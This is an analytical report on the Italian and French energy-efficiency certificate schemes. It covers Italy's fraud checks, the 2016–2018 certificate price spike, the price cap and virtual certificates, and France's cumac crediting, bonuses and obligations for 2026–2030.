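Some of the cancelled files must have described real work with poor records. Inspectors visited seven sites for 2,893 standard forms in 2017, so nearly all of the findings came from paperwork. A paper check can show that an invoice is missing or a signature is false, but it often cannot show whether a boiler exists. In the Turin case, the police classed only about half of the projects they examined as fictitious, even though the companies were under criminal investigation.

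The 95% is also not a reliable estimate of how common irregular files were in the scheme as a whole, because the results don't look like those of a random sample. The GSE draws up a yearly programme of checks under criteria in the ministerial decree and submits it to the ministries for approval. The GSE reports that in 2025 it completed 263 checks and cancelled 256 files (97%), all belonging to one company, so that rate can't be applied to Italian projects in general. In 2017 the GSE may likewise have worked through all the files of companies it already suspected.

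The GSE's checks alone leave a wide range for the share of standard forms that were irregular. Suppose companies had filed 40,000 forms in all, an invented total, and the GSE cancelled 10,000 of the 10,600 it checked. The irregular share would be 25% if every unchecked form was sound and over 98% if every one was bad. Checking even a few hundred forms picked at random, with a visit to each site, would have narrowed the range.

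The first year's checks also did not cover much of the scheme. The standard forms checked in 2017 were worth about 414,000 certificates a year. In the first four months of 2018 alone, the GSE recognised 463,242 certificates for standard forms, according to its *Procedimenti amministrativi conclusi e titoli di efficienza energetica riconosciuti* (2018).

The GSE relied on paper checks partly because of cost. The average standard form checked in 2017 was worth 142 certificates a year, whereas the average project that inspectors visited under the other methods was worth almost 7,900, as many as about 55 standard forms. Di Santo and colleagues put the GSE's spending on information, assessment and checks at around 14 million euros in 2016, or roughly 1,100 euros for each of the 12,500 or so applications it received that year. Even so, 142 certificates were worth about 25,000 euros a year, and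 visiting a sample of the addresses would have cost little by comparison.

### The dispute over the revocations

The GSE defended itself by saying it had asked for a change. FIRSTonline writes that the GSE repeatedly told governments and ministers from 2015 that self-declaration could encourage crime, and that they acted only in 2017. The timing of the reform is at least consistent with this. The Ministero dello Sviluppo Economico opened its public consultation on new rules on 31 July 2015 with *Proposte per il potenziamento e la qualifica del meccanismo dei Certificati Bianchi* (2015), which the GSE helped to draft. The decree followed almost 18 months later, and companies kept filing standard forms in the meantime.

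Confindustria's energy committee and two trade associations, Federesco for ESCos and Fiper for renewable energy producers, took the other side. They complained that decisions were slow and unpredictable and said that companies could get results only by going to court. Confindustria and Fiper wanted the government to move some of the GSE's responsibilities to the energy regulator. But they accepted that the trouble had begun with the decree of January 2017, which left basic questions open, such as which savings counted as additional.

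The two sides also disagree about the delays. GSE reported that it made over 98% of its 2017 decisions within the legal time limit, whereas Goldoni found that an application took about a year and a half. GSE may have been timing single decisions, for example, and Goldoni the whole process up to a first certificate.

They also disagreed about why applications fell from 5,695 in 2017 to 2,211 in 2018. The GSE saw the drop as proof that many of the earlier applications had been false. But only 2,324 of the 2017 applications used standard forms. If the two yearly totals are comparable, other applications still fell by at least a third, so the end of self-declaration cannot explain the whole drop. The stricter baseline and the delays probably explain much of the rest.

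The ESCos' more serious complaint was that the GSE had reversed its own approvals. Esco Unite's *Osservazioni e proposte D.L. 77/2021, C. 3146 Governo*, a submission by an association of energy service companies, describes blanket cancellations several years after approval, based on the GSE's reinterpretation of the cases. It says that 97% of the checked files lost their incentives, which matches the GSE's figure for 2017. The complaint has some force, because an ESCo that had done the work, passed the money to its client and kept only the papers required at the time could face ruin if the GSE later asked for more. But a company that had invented its projects would make the same complaint, and checking documents years later is a poor way to tell the two apart.

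The GSE cancelled the 256 files in 2025, eight years after it first checked the company, which it does not name, and ruled against it in 2017. A judgment by the regional administrative court of Lazio had obliged the GSE to reopen the case. The GSE reports that it then carried out a new paper-based check and again withdrew the company's right to the incentives, this time for every file.

### Buildings, factories and the new method

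Most of the frauds involved buildings. Di Santo and colleagues explain that false documents and data are easier to produce for a building than for a factory. Italy has millions of boilers, and few owners keep records of replacements. A steelworks is hard to invent because it has fuel bills, production figures and staff who can be asked about a new furnace, and its certificates are worth enough to justify an inspection.

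The counting method probably mattered as much as the type of site. Few of the published sheets covered industrial equipment, so factories mostly had to use the metered method. In 2017 industry earned about 3.5 million certificates from metered projects and only around 50,000 from the simpler methods. Criminals who wanted to use the standard form therefore had to claim for buildings. We can't tell from these cases how much fraud there would have been if factories had been able to declare their savings on the standard form, or if homes had needed meters.

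The decree of January 2017 closed the standard form to new projects, with a transition period that ended in September. The sample-based method that replaced it requires applicants to submit a proposal before work starts, take measurements for at least a year and then apply for certificates. The GSE checks the measurements and the documents showing that the work took place. A fraudster would now have to invent a year of readings from identifiable buildings and wait more than a year for the first payment.

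The decree also gave owners a reason to pay attention. An ESCo now needs the owner's delegation to file a project and manage the certificates, and the owner shares responsibility for any fault the GSE finds. Someone filing a false application can no longer simply name a stranger as the beneficiary, but would have to forge a delegation or find an owner willing to take part.

These safeguards cost money on honest projects too. Di Santo and colleagues warned in 2018 that compulsory sampling, even for simple jobs, would make it harder to bring new projects into the scheme. In 2025, projects using the sample method earned less than 1% of the certificates recognised for efficiency projects. The safeguards may not be the only reason, because the government's energy strategies of 2013 and 2017 directed building owners towards tax reductions and a separate heating subsidy.

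## Italy: the price rise of 2016 to 2018

Italian certificates were cheap for more than ten years. The tariff contribution, which distributors recover from energy bills for each certificate, stayed between 87 and 115 euros for every obligation year from 2005 to 2015. Between October 2016 and February 2018, the exchange price rose from about 155 euros to nearly 500, although a certificate still represented one tonne of oil equivalent (toe). The government ended the rise by limiting the tariff contribution and selling distributors certificates that represented no energy savings.

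### How far the price rose

The first big jump came in November 2016, when the price rose 54% in five trading sessions. The energy regulator, ARERA, opened an inquiry on 1 December and published the results the following April in *Resoconto dell'indagine conoscitiva relativa all'andamento del mercato dei titoli di efficienza energetica* (2017). The first five prices below come from that inquiry (the October figure is calculated from the November rise), and the last two come from Goldoni.

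| Date | Exchange price (euros) |
|---|---|
| End of October 2016 | about 155 |
| End of November 2016 | almost 240 |
| January 2017 | about 190 |
| End of February 2017 | about 267 |
| End of March 2017 | about 206 |
| February 2018 | almost 500 |
| Autumn 2018 | 250 |

The contribution moved more smoothly because it reflects a whole obligation year, which runs from June to May. It was 114.83 euros for 2015, 191.40 for 2016 and 311.45 for 2017. Goldoni writes that at the 2017 value, the cost to energy bills was heading towards 2 billion euros a year.

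Much of this money went to investments that companies had decided on when they expected about 100 euros per certificate. A furnace that saved 1,000 toe a year and had the typical industrial tau earned some 3,360 certificates a year, worth 336,000 euros at the old price and about a million euros at 300 euros each. The decree that ended the rise described prices as out of proportion both to those at the time of the investments and to the cost of the technology.

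### A refund that followed the market

Until the 2012 obligation year, the refund formula did not include the price of certificates. The regulator adjusted the previous year's refund for household energy prices, lowering it when those prices rose, because customers then had more reason to save energy without support. A distributor that expected a refund of about 90 euros per certificate gained or lost the full difference between that amount and the price it paid.

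A decree of December 2012 required the regulator, ARERA, to make the refund reflect the market price. From 2013 ARERA calculated the refund in two steps. A year ahead, it announced a provisional figure based on the last refund and on energy prices. When the year ended, it moved that figure towards the average exchange price of the previous twelve months, and a limit in the formula kept the result within 2 euros of the average. The provisional figure for 2016 was 118.37 euros and the final one was 191.40, so by then the provisional figure had little effect on the final one.

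Suppose a distributor needs 100,000 certificates, pays the average price and gets back 2 euros less than it paid.

| Average price (euros) | Distributor pays (million euros) | Energy bills refund (million euros) | Distributor bears (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 0.2 |

When the price triples, the distributor's own cost stays the same, and people who pay energy bills bear the whole increase.

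A distributor could still gain by buying more cheaply than its rivals. If it made 40% of all purchases on the exchange and bargained 10 euros off each certificate, the average price and its refund would both fall by 4 euros, leaving it 6 euros better off per certificate. But if every distributor bargained 10 euros off, the refund would fall by 10 euros and none would gain, so the rule gave distributors no reason to bring the average price down.

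The refund rules also rewarded buying early in a rising market. With a refund of 191.40 euros, a distributor that bought at the end of October 2016 gained about 36 euros per certificate, while one that bought at the end of February 2017 lost about 76. Once distributors expected a rise, they had a reason to buy sooner, which pushed the price up further. Goldoni quotes Di Santo's similar judgement that the refund rules led to buying strategies that did nothing to counter rising prices.

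There was also no ceiling on the price. ARERA had avoided stating a maximum refund or a fine in euros because it feared that traders would treat either number as a target. A distributor short of certificates could pay a high price and recover most of it, or risk a fine of unknown size.

The refund rule cannot have started the rise, though, because it had applied since 2013 and the contribution barely changed over the next three years, at 110, 106 and 115 euros. Something else must have pushed the price up in 2016, and the rule meant that buyers put up little resistance.

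### Obligations that distributors had put off

Demand had grown much faster than the official targets. Distributors could meet part of each year's obligation late, and many did. By the middle of 2016 they had covered just under 63% of what they owed for 2015, and they still owed some certificates for 2014. ARERA added these arrears to the new obligation of 9.51 million certificates, which brought total demand for 2016 to almost 13 million. This total had been between 7.6 and 7.9 million in each of the three years before 2015, and 9.8 million in 2015.

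To avoid a penalty in May 2017, distributors had to deliver only about 6.2 million of the 13 million certificates, made up of 60% of the 2016 obligation and whatever remained from 2014. ARERA's percentages imply that all accounts together held around 6.5 million certificates at the end of March 2017, of which distributors held about 5 million. The market therefore had barely enough for the minimum and about half of the full amount. A year earlier, distributors had already reached their minimum by the end of March.

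In a market this tight, a small shortage can move the price a lot. Distributors need a fixed number of certificates whatever they cost, and supply cannot rise quickly in response to a high price because a project takes many months to build and certify. The fall in January 2017 fits this explanation. The average price that month was 14% below the price at the last session of December, and the fall came just as the GSE released the quarterly certificates for old standard-form projects, about 600,000 at a time.

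### Costlier projects and stricter checks

ARERA also argued that the scheme had used up its easy projects. Ordinary equipment had improved, so a project had to achieve more before it earned any credit, which required a larger investment. In the standard economic model, demand is a fixed quantity and each further certificate costs more to produce than the last. This model can account for a lasting rise in price, and even a steep one if the obligation grows beyond what cheap projects can supply.

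Project costs do not easily explain why the price rose by half in November, fell in January, rose by a third in February and fell by 23% in March. The cost of rebuilding a furnace does not change like that from month to month, and companies had already paid for nearly all the projects that were producing certificates at the time. ARERA expected higher prices to bring in more ambitious projects, but the number of applications fell from 12,524 in 2016 to 5,695 in 2017. The closure of the standard form explains part of the fall, and the new baseline rules probably discouraged other applicants. The figures are therefore a poor test of how companies respond to price alone, but they do show that no new supply arrived in time.

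Many sellers blamed the GSE. Goldoni reports that in early 2017 the trade association Fiper asked companies active in the market why certificates were scarce. The most common answers were excessive strictness in recognising certificates (36%) and a lack of clear rules (32%). Only 12% chose excessive obligations and 8% rising project costs. These companies had an interest in easier approvals, and Goldoni does not say how many replied.

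The record of refusals only partly supports the sellers. In the second half of 2015 the GSE refused 54% of the certificates that companies asked for. It refused an average of 25% from June 2016 to March 2017, and 21% in the first two months of 2017. By this measure the GSE was becoming less strict while the price rose. The number of certificates issued also grew, from 5.0 million in 2015 to 5.5 million in 2016 and 5.8 million in 2017.

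Earlier refusals could still have had a delayed effect. An ESCo, normally a seller, might have to buy certificates on the exchange if it had promised them to a distributor and its application was then refused. ARERA raised this possibility but gave no figures for it. The GSE was also reopening projects it had approved years before, so sellers could not be sure how many certificates they would have.

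The GSE's strictness and revocations probably mattered more towards the end of the price rise. The standard forms that it began to check in 2017 accounted for roughly a sixth of the automatic quarterly flow. In the first nine months of 2018 the GSE issued about 2.9 million certificates, down from 4.7 million in the same months of 2017. That drop came too late to explain the price in November 2016, but it may help explain why the price stayed so high in early 2018.

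### The end of tau

The decree of January 2017 probably did not cause a shortage by removing tau, although new industrial projects would earn their certificates much more slowly without it. GSE recognised the first certificates under the new rules in 2019, a year after the price had peaked, and until then older projects went on earning certificates with tau.

The end of tau could therefore raise the price in 2016 and 2017 only through expectations. A distributor that foresaw a shortage in 2019 had a reason to buy certificates in 2017 and hold them. The same decree gave it a second reason by cutting the time for completing an obligation from two further years to one, so the arrears for both 2016 and 2017 would fall due in May 2019.

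These changes came too late for anyone to plan for them with confidence. The government should have set the obligations for the years after 2016 by the end of 2015. It sent a draft to the regulator on 30 November 2016, after the price had jumped, and published the decree on 3 April 2017. Companies could keep certificates for later years, but for most of the 2016 obligation year they traded them without knowing how many the law would require in those years.

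### Hoarding

A seller who expects the price to rise may also hold certificates back, and the inquiry looked for signs of this. From October 2016 to March 2017, the total stock grew by about 2.8 million certificates, while the stock held by companies without an obligation grew by less than 100,000, so these companies' share of the total fell from 39% to 23%. Pure traders, who carry out no projects, held fewer than 150,000. Most new certificates evidently went to distributors soon after they were issued, which ARERA suggests was because many ESCos are small and need the cash.

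Distributors did not seem to be speculating either, as they resold almost nothing except in December 2016, when they sold nearly 300,000 certificates. Two companies sold 99.6% of these to firms in their own groups that had taken over gas networks and the obligations attached to them. The company that runs the exchange had also ruled out anomalous conduct after the first jump, in a note sent on 28 November 2016, according to ARERA's *Deliberazione 28 aprile 2017 292/2017/E/efr* (2017), which closed the inquiry.

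This is good evidence against large-scale hoarding in those months, but it does not rule out withholding on a smaller scale. Companies without an obligation still held about 1.5 million certificates in March 2017, equal to the volume traded in about a dozen average sessions on the exchange. They may already have promised some of these to distributors under private contracts. When buyers need a fixed quantity, a few sellers who wait can raise the price for everyone. The inquiry ended in March 2017, when the price was near 206 euros, so its findings do not cover the later climb to almost 500 euros.

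### Where the regulator and its critic disagree

ARERA attributed the tension in the market to long uncertainty over the rules, poor coordination between the demand and the supply that the government controlled, and the expectation that supply would shrink. It did not list its own refund formula as a cause, yet it ended the inquiry by suggesting that the refund should respond more slowly to the exchange price and take account of private deals. By ARERA's own account, since 2013 the refund had been the only part of the scheme whose rules it still set, so it had some reason to look for causes elsewhere.

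Goldoni also blames the rules, but he blames the GSE more. He describes a probable vicious circle in which the GSE examined projects more strictly because it feared overpaying companies, the strictness reduced the supply of certificates, and the resulting high price overpaid the owners of approved projects. He also shows that the two authorities had disagreed for years about how the scheme should work. The GSE wanted the incentive to bear some relation to a project's cost. The regulator replied in 2014 that the market was supposed to set a certificate's value, and that tying it to each project's cost would hamper trade.

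The circle fits 2018, when the number of certificates issued collapsed, better than 2016, when it was growing. The postponed obligations are a more convincing cause of the first jump, and uncertainty about the next decree added to the pressure. These explanations are compatible, since arrears, late rules and expected shortages all raised demand for the same limited stock. The evidence on what caused the final rise is thinner, and nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

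### The cap and the virtual certificate

The price began to fall in early 2018, when drafts of a new decree leaked to the market. The decree of 10 May restored the two extra years distributors had been allowed to complete an obligation. It capped the contribution at 250 euros, at first for obligations up to 2020, and included private deals in the calculation when they were cheaper, according to ARERA.

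Distributors could recover nearly all of what they paid for a certificate up to 250 euros, but they had to bear anything above that themselves. Sellers could therefore ask for 250 euros without much resistance, but not much more, and by the autumn the price had settled at exactly that level. The regulator had feared this outcome when it refused to name a maximum.

The cap alone would not have helped a distributor that could find no certificates to buy, so the decree also provided virtual ones. For each virtual certificate, a distributor pays the GSE 260 euros minus the contribution, up to a maximum of 15 euros, and gets no refund for it. With the contribution at 250 euros, the costs compare as follows.

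| Exchange price (euros) | Real certificate, after refund | Virtual certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 10 |
| 260 | 10 | 10 |
| 300 | 50 | 10 |

At a price of 260 euros, a distributor has no financial reason to prefer a certificate that represents a tonne of oil saved over a virtual one that represents no saving. Above that price the distributor is better off with the virtual certificate, so 260 euros is in effect the most that a distributor able to use virtual certificates will pay for a real one. A small fall in the contribution does not change this ceiling, because it raises the net cost of both kinds by the same amount. If the contribution falls below 245 euros, the 15-euro maximum applies and the ceiling drops to the contribution plus 15 euros.

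People who pay energy bills contribute 250 euros towards a real certificate and nothing towards a virtual one. Goldoni regards the 10 euros that distributors pay for a virtual certificate as equivalent to a penalty. It acts like the fixed penalties that cap prices in other schemes, but a 10-euro penalty would deter nobody if distributors could buy virtual certificates freely.

The decree therefore limits the use of virtual certificates. A distributor with an obligation of 100,000 certificates, for example, must cover at least 60,000 in the first year and may postpone the other 40,000. It must hold real certificates for 30% of that minimum, or 18,000, before it can request virtual ones for the remaining 42,000. It has then complied with the law for that year, but has delivered certified savings equal to 18% of its full obligation. In 2019 the government added that the distributor must keep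 the real certificates in its account from the day of the request until it settles the obligation.

The ministry had sent the draft decree to ARERA on 5 April 2018 for its opinion. According to Goldoni, the regulator objected that the scheme would fall short of the savings Italy had promised the European Union unless distributors later replaced the virtual certificates with real ones. The arithmetic is correct, but it is less clear how much the virtual certificates reduced energy savings in practice, because a distributor that used one during a shortage might otherwise have paid a fine or outbid a rival for an existing certificate, and neither would have saved any energy. Savings would be lost later if the 260 limit on the price discouraged companies from building new projects.

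Two other ideas would have restrained the refund. The regulator's was to make it respond more slowly to the exchange price, which would have left distributors with more of the cost of a sudden rise. Goldoni also mentions a proposal by the economist De Paoli to base the maximum on the expected long-term price of imported energy, as a measure of what a saving is worth to the country. Either change would have given distributors more reason to bargain, but would not have made up the shortage of certificates.

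### From shortage to smaller obligations

ARERA approved revised rules for the contribution in July 2020. They still govern the refund, and under them the exchange operator publishes a yearly count of the certificates available in companies' accounts. The larger change came in May 2021, when a new decree set the obligations for 2021 to 2024. Distributors owed 2.42 million certificates for 2024, whereas under the 2017 decree they would have owed around 7 million for 2020, based on Goldoni's figure of two thirds of a national target of 11 million.

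The government thus relieved the shortage mainly by requiring fewer certificates. The GSE recognised fewer than 800,000 certificates for efficiency projects in 2025, compared with 5.8 million issued in 2017. The 2021 decree also tried to increase supply by letting companies ask the GSE for a preliminary assessment before submitting a full project, but companies made only 25 requests in 2025.

Distributors now use few virtual certificates. To settle the 2024 obligation year, including arrears, they handed in 1,946,196 certificates, of which 58,762 (3%) were virtual. They paid 12.65 euros for each virtual certificate, which is 260 minus that year's contribution of 247.35. They also delivered 204,002 real certificates to replace virtual ones used for the 2018 to 2022 obligations. They therefore made up more than three times the savings that the new virtual certificates left missing, which partly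 answers the regulator's objection. The GSE put the total cost of compliance for 2024 at about 519 million euros.

The price has stayed close to the level that the cap set. It averaged 247.80 euros on the exchange in 2025, 0.3% less than the year before. Private deals averaged 222.29 euros, but that figure includes transfers at a nominal price of a euro or less. Without them, private deals were only about 2.50 euros cheaper than the exchange. In the first five months of 2025, certificates on the exchange cost around 249 euros, less than 2 euros above the contribution for that obligation year. The refund still follows the market closely, as it did in 2016, but it now cannot exceed 250 euros.

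Scarcity may also be holding the price up. At the end of 2025, after distributors had handed in about a million certificates in November, some 551,000 remained in accounts other than the GSE's. GME counted 1,640,163 in those accounts on 31 May 2026, about 380,000 more than the GSE's forecast for the year implied. Distributors then needed roughly 660,000 more to reach the legal minimum and 2.1 million to meet their full obligation. If GME counted before they handed in certificates for the May deadline, there were more than enough to reach the minimum but too few to meet the full obligation.

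The GSE held a further 3,491,072 certificates in its own account, more than twice as many as all the other accounts combined. It had bought them back from the owners of cogeneration plants, and the rules do not allow it to resell them. A distributor that runs short therefore cannot buy these real certificates from the GSE, though it can buy virtual ones.

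## France: certificates counted over a measure's lifetime

France still relies on the fixed credits that Italy largely abandoned in 2017. Standard sheets, which each set the credit for one type of job, accounted for 89% of French certificates between January 2022 and June 2026, according to the July issue of the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Lettre d'information "Certificats d'économies d'énergie"* (2026). France also credits the savings expected over a measure's whole life at once. Its unit is the kilowatt-hour cumac, from the French for "cumulated and discounted". A billion of these make one terawatt-hour cumac (TWhc), the unit for national targets.

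### From a loft to the register

Suppose an energy supplier, or a firm under contract to it, offers to pay part of the cost of insulating a household's loft. Under the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Code de l'énergie*, the supplier must promise the money in writing before the work begins, and no later than 14 days after the household commits to the job. It must pay before it applies for certificates. The rule is meant to show that the supplier helped bring the work about, but it is a weak test of additionality, because a household that signed a contract two weeks before the promise would probably have insulated the loft anyway.

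The credit for loft insulation comes from a standard sheet, which uses the average state of similar buildings as its baseline rather than the condition of the house being insulated. For a new boiler or heat pump, the baseline is the average product on the market, or the legal minimum if the market data predate a new regulation. If no sheet covers a measure, a company can submit its own calculation, but only if the savings take more than three years to repay the investment. Italy's GSE used a similar test.

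Random checks on a batch of finished jobs come next. In the general case for 2026, at least 15% of the batch must pass an on-site inspection and at least 30% must pass a check by phone or email. If more than 14% of the inspections find faults, the supplier may file only the jobs that inspectors visited, and must first correct the faulty ones. The ministry had planned to lower that limit to 10% in 2026 but in July postponed the change until 2028. Even so, French inspectors visit far more sites than the GSE's inspectors did when checking standard forms in 2017.

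The supplier then files an application covering many jobs. The ministry has two months to decide on standard jobs and six months to decide on individually calculated ones. It credits the certificates, each worth one kWh cumac, to the supplier's account in the national register. The supplier must keep the supporting documents for nine years.

The supplier can keep the certificates or sell them by private contract. Account holders report the quantity and price of each sale to the register, and since July 2024 they have also had to report contracts for future delivery. The buyer must check who earned the certificates, how that company inspected the work and whether it has ties to the inspectors. A decree of 26 June 2026, listed in ATEE's *Veille réglementaire #juin 2026* (2026), requires traders who are neither obliged nor entitled to earn certificates to get the ministry's consent to hold an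 account.

On the 1 July after an obligation period ends, the register's manager cancels enough certificates in each obliged party's account to meet its obligation, starting with the oldest. A surplus can count towards the next period. Certificates issued since January 2026 expire after 12 years.

### Delegates

A supplier may hand its obligation to another firm, called a delegate. Unlike an Italian ESCo, the delegate then owes the certificates itself. A supplier that delegates its whole obligation is no longer an obliged party.

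To qualify for the period from 2026 to 2030, a delegate must take on at least 0.3 TWhc of obligations and have its quality management independently certified. It must also show the ministry its accounts and its capacity to produce certificates. It cannot delegate the obligation further. If it fails, the obligation returns to the original supplier, so a supplier has good reason to check a delegate's finances carefully before signing.

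Delegation should suit small suppliers, which would otherwise have to find installers, arrange inspections and prepare files for relatively few certificates. A supplier can delegate its whole obligation, whatever its size, but one that delegates only part must transfer at least 2 TWhc to each delegate. In the four weeks after 4 November 2025, 22 delegates applied for the new period, according to *6ème période des certificats d'économie d'énergie* (2025), a presentation by the government's energy and climate directorate (DGEC).

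### Calculating the kWh cumac

Take a measure that saves 1,000 kWh a year for 30 years. Without discounting, it would save 30,000 kWh. France applies a discount rate of 4%, so the total depends slightly on whether the discount starts in the first year or the second. The energy code settles this by reducing only the savings in the years after the first. DGEC describes the same calculation, in which each year's saving is the previous year's divided by 1.04. The credit is therefore:

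1,000 × (1 + 1/1.04 + 1/1.04^2 + … + 1/1.04^29)

= 1,000 × (1 − 1/1.04^30) / (1 − 1/1.04) ≈ 17,984 kWh cumac

Discounting the first year too would give 17,292. Under the French rule, a kilowatt-hour saved in the thirtieth year counts 32% as much as one saved in the first. The table shows the credit for the same yearly saving over different lifetimes.

| Life (years) | Energy saved (kWh) | Credit (kWh cumac) |
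|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 8,435 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 14,134 |
| 30 | 30,000 | 17,984 |

If the loft insulation saves 5,000 kWh a year for 30 years, it earns 89,920 kWh cumac, or about 90 MWh cumac. At 8.49 euros per MWh cumac, a recent average price for ordinary certificates, the certificates are worth 763 euros. The household receives only part of this, because the supplier also has to pay for inspections and paperwork.

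Under its tau coefficient, Italy still issued certificates over five years of operation, but a French supplier receives all of them soon after the work is finished. If the owner demolishes the house ten years later, the supplier will probably have already used the certificates.

France normally refuses certificates for replacing equipment that has already earned them until the lifetime on that equipment's sheet has ended, so that the same years aren't credited twice. The government relaxed this rule for 16 types of boiler job in an order of 4 September 2026, described in Batiweb's *CEE : le remplacement anticipé des chaudières facilité*. The exception covers work that began before 2021, on sheets with lifetimes of 16 to 21 years. The ministry argued that the old rule was slowing the switch to heat pumps and heat networks, but an advisory body, the Conseil supérieur de l'énergie, opposed the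 change.

For example, if the owner of a boiler with a 17-year lifetime replaces it after seven years, just over half of its credit covers years when it will no longer be running. The heat pump that replaces it earns a full credit of its own. The two credits will overlap unless the new one uses the replaced boiler as its baseline.

### Bonus multipliers

The code lets the government multiply the credit for work it wants to favour, taking into account who benefits, the type of work, its location and how much greenhouse gas it avoids. The extra certificates look the same in the register as any others, but they represent no estimated energy saving.

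The sheet for connecting blocks of flats to a heat network is a good example. From September 2022 to June 2026, companies committed to connect 274,914 flats under a bonus scheme. The credit for this work was 16,395 GWh cumac before the bonus and 94,322 with it. Dividing by the number of flats and using the same price of 8.49 euros gives these averages:

| Per flat | Before bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
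| Credit (MWh cumac) | 59.6 | 343.1 |
| Value (euros) | 506 | 2,913 |

A supplier that owes 3,431 MWh cumac would have to connect about 58 flats without the bonus but only ten with it, although the bonus doesn't change how much energy each flat saves. Companies had paid 236 million euros for 106,646 of these flats, or about 2,213 euros each, so roughly three quarters of the certificates' value reached the owners.

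The bonus for replacing household boilers is even larger. The ministry estimates that the 1.59 million replacements since 2019 correspond to 628.5 TWhc of certificates. Only 102.25 TWhc can count towards France's savings target under EU law, and the other 526.25 TWhc is bonus. On average, about six certificates represent one certificate's worth of estimated savings, and actual savings may differ from the estimates.

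There is a reasonable case for awarding more certificates for some savings than for others. Replacing an oil boiler with a heat pump avoids more carbon dioxide than the energy saving alone suggests, and the ministry estimates that all these replacements together avoid 5.5 million tonnes a year. But unless the government raises the obligation to compensate, bonuses also make the target easier to meet, because each bonus certificate replaces one that a supplier would otherwise have had to earn through a saving elsewhere.

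Of the 2,617 TWhc of certificates issued from January 2022 to October 2025, 892 TWhc (34%) came from bonuses. France leaves bonuses out when it reports its savings to the EU, so the government knows about the gap between certificates and savings.

### Certificates for funding programmes

A supplier can also earn certificates by paying into an approved programme for training, information or other support. The April issue of the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Lettre d'information "Certificats d'économies d'énergie"* (2026) describes a draft programme called PEPITE, which would train staff in public buildings and run an energy-saving contest across 1,300 of them. Another programme pays for evaluating the certificate scheme and detecting fraud. A third helps low-income households lease electric cars.

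Suppliers that fund a programme receive certificates based on how much they pay, not on an estimate of the energy saved. DGEC's *Comité de pilotage CEE Préparation de la 6e période (P6)* (2025) gives the terms for a programme that advises households on renovation. Suppliers were to pay 47 million euros for 6.714 TWh cumac of ordinary certificates and 53 million for 6.625 TWh cumac of low-income certificates, or 7 and 8 euros per MWh cumac. Later that year, low-income certificates for immediate delivery cost about 15 euros per MWh cumac on the market, so funding the programme was a much cheaper way to get them.

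Training may well save energy, but nobody could credibly say how much one course saves. A fixed rate per euro removes the need for an estimate. The government limits the resulting inflation by capping programmes at 500 TWhc for 2026 to 2030, just under a tenth of the planned obligation. Programmes produced 217 TWhc of certificates in the period to October 2025. If none of those were bonus certificates, only about 58% of the certificates issued in those years represented estimated savings from actual work.

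### The low-income obligation and its price

Every obliged party has a separate target for work that benefits households in energy poverty, which the rules define mainly by income. The government sets this target as a fraction of the ordinary obligation, currently 0.364. A supplier that owes 1,000 MWh cumac of ordinary certificates therefore owes another 364 MWh cumac of low-income ones.

Low-income certificates can also cover the ordinary obligation, but ordinary certificates can't cover the low-income one. The price of low-income certificates should therefore not stay below the ordinary price for long, because buyers would use the cheaper low-income certificates for both obligations. The two prices should be close when low-income certificates are plentiful, and only the low-income price should rise when they are scarce.

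The table shows DGEC's price figures, in euros per MWh cumac, for the 27 months to about autumn 2025. The spot price is for immediate delivery, while the average also includes transfers under older contracts.

| Type of certificate | Start, around mid-2023 | End, around autumn 2025 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, average | 7.23 | 8.49 | 15 |
| Ordinary, spot | 7.81 | 9.18 | 15 |
| Low-income, average | 7.64 | 11.67 | 20 |
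| Low-income, spot | 8.30 | 15.58 | 20 |

The penalty caps these prices. It was 15 euros per MWh cumac for both ordinary and low-income certificates from 2018 to 2021, and rose to 20 for low-income certificates in 2022. The low-income spot price of 15.58 euros would have exceeded the old cap. Ordinary certificates stayed well below their cap, so their price depends on the cost of the work and on how many certificates suppliers already hold, not on the penalty.

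At the average prices in the table, the certificates for the loft would be worth 1,049 euros in a low-income home and 763 euros in other homes. The difference gives suppliers a reason to look for poorer households, but it also means companies have more to gain from classifying a household as poor.

### Raising the obligation midway

A supplier's obligation depends on how much energy it sells above a threshold. The government multiplies this amount by a coefficient, which differs for each fuel. Natural gas shows how much the requirement has changed since 2018:

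| Years | Ordinary obligation (kWh cumac per kWh sold) | Low-income fraction | Both obligations (kWh cumac per kWh sold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2021 | 0.278 | 0.333 | 0.371 |
| 2022 | 0.422 | 0.412 | 0.596 |
| 2023–2025 | 0.485 | 0.620 | 0.786 |
| 2026–2030 | 0.827 | 0.364 | 1.128 |

The 2023 increase came midway through the 2022–2025 period and raised a gas supplier's ordinary obligation by 15% and its low-income obligation by 73%. DGEC explains that the government wanted to stop certificate prices from falling, which they had been doing because companies held a large surplus, especially of low-income certificates.

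It succeeded, perhaps too well. By July 2025 the low-income surplus had gone, and the spot price was rising towards almost double its level of two years earlier. As in Italy, supply could not increase at once when demand jumped. The delay between the decision and the shortage also made it hard for the government to judge how large the increase should be.

If the obligation had not changed, a low certificate price would have reduced the money available for insulation and heat pumps, and some installers might have left the market. But changing an obligation midway moves money between companies for reasons unrelated to their efficiency. A supplier that had stored low-income certificates gained, while one that had planned to buy them later paid more. Companies that expect further changes may hold extra certificates as insurance, which would make certificates scarcer again.

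For the new period, the government lowered the low-income fraction but raised the ordinary coefficients. For gas, the two changes nearly cancel out, and the low-income obligation remains at 0.30 kWh cumac per kWh sold. The ordinary obligation rises by 71%.

### The period from 2026 to 2030

The current rules come from the Ministère de l'Économie's *Décret no 2025-1048 du 30 octobre 2025* (2025). The government designed the coefficients to produce 1,050 TWhc a year, with 770 TWhc from ordinary certificates and 280 TWhc from low-income ones. If every measure lasted 30 years and earned no bonus, one year's work would cut energy use by about 58 TWh in its first year, not by 1,050 TWh.

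The target is also a forecast, because it assumes a certain volume of energy sales. ÉS's *Mémo CEE* (2026), an energy supplier's guide, puts the planned total for 2022 to 2025 at 3,100 TWhc. Sales were lower than expected, and the ministry's latest estimate of what suppliers owed is 2,819 TWhc, or 705 a year. 1,050 a year is 49% more than that.

The decree also lowers the threshold for road fuel from 7,000 cubic metres a year to 500. This brings in smaller companies, which probably creates more business for delegates.

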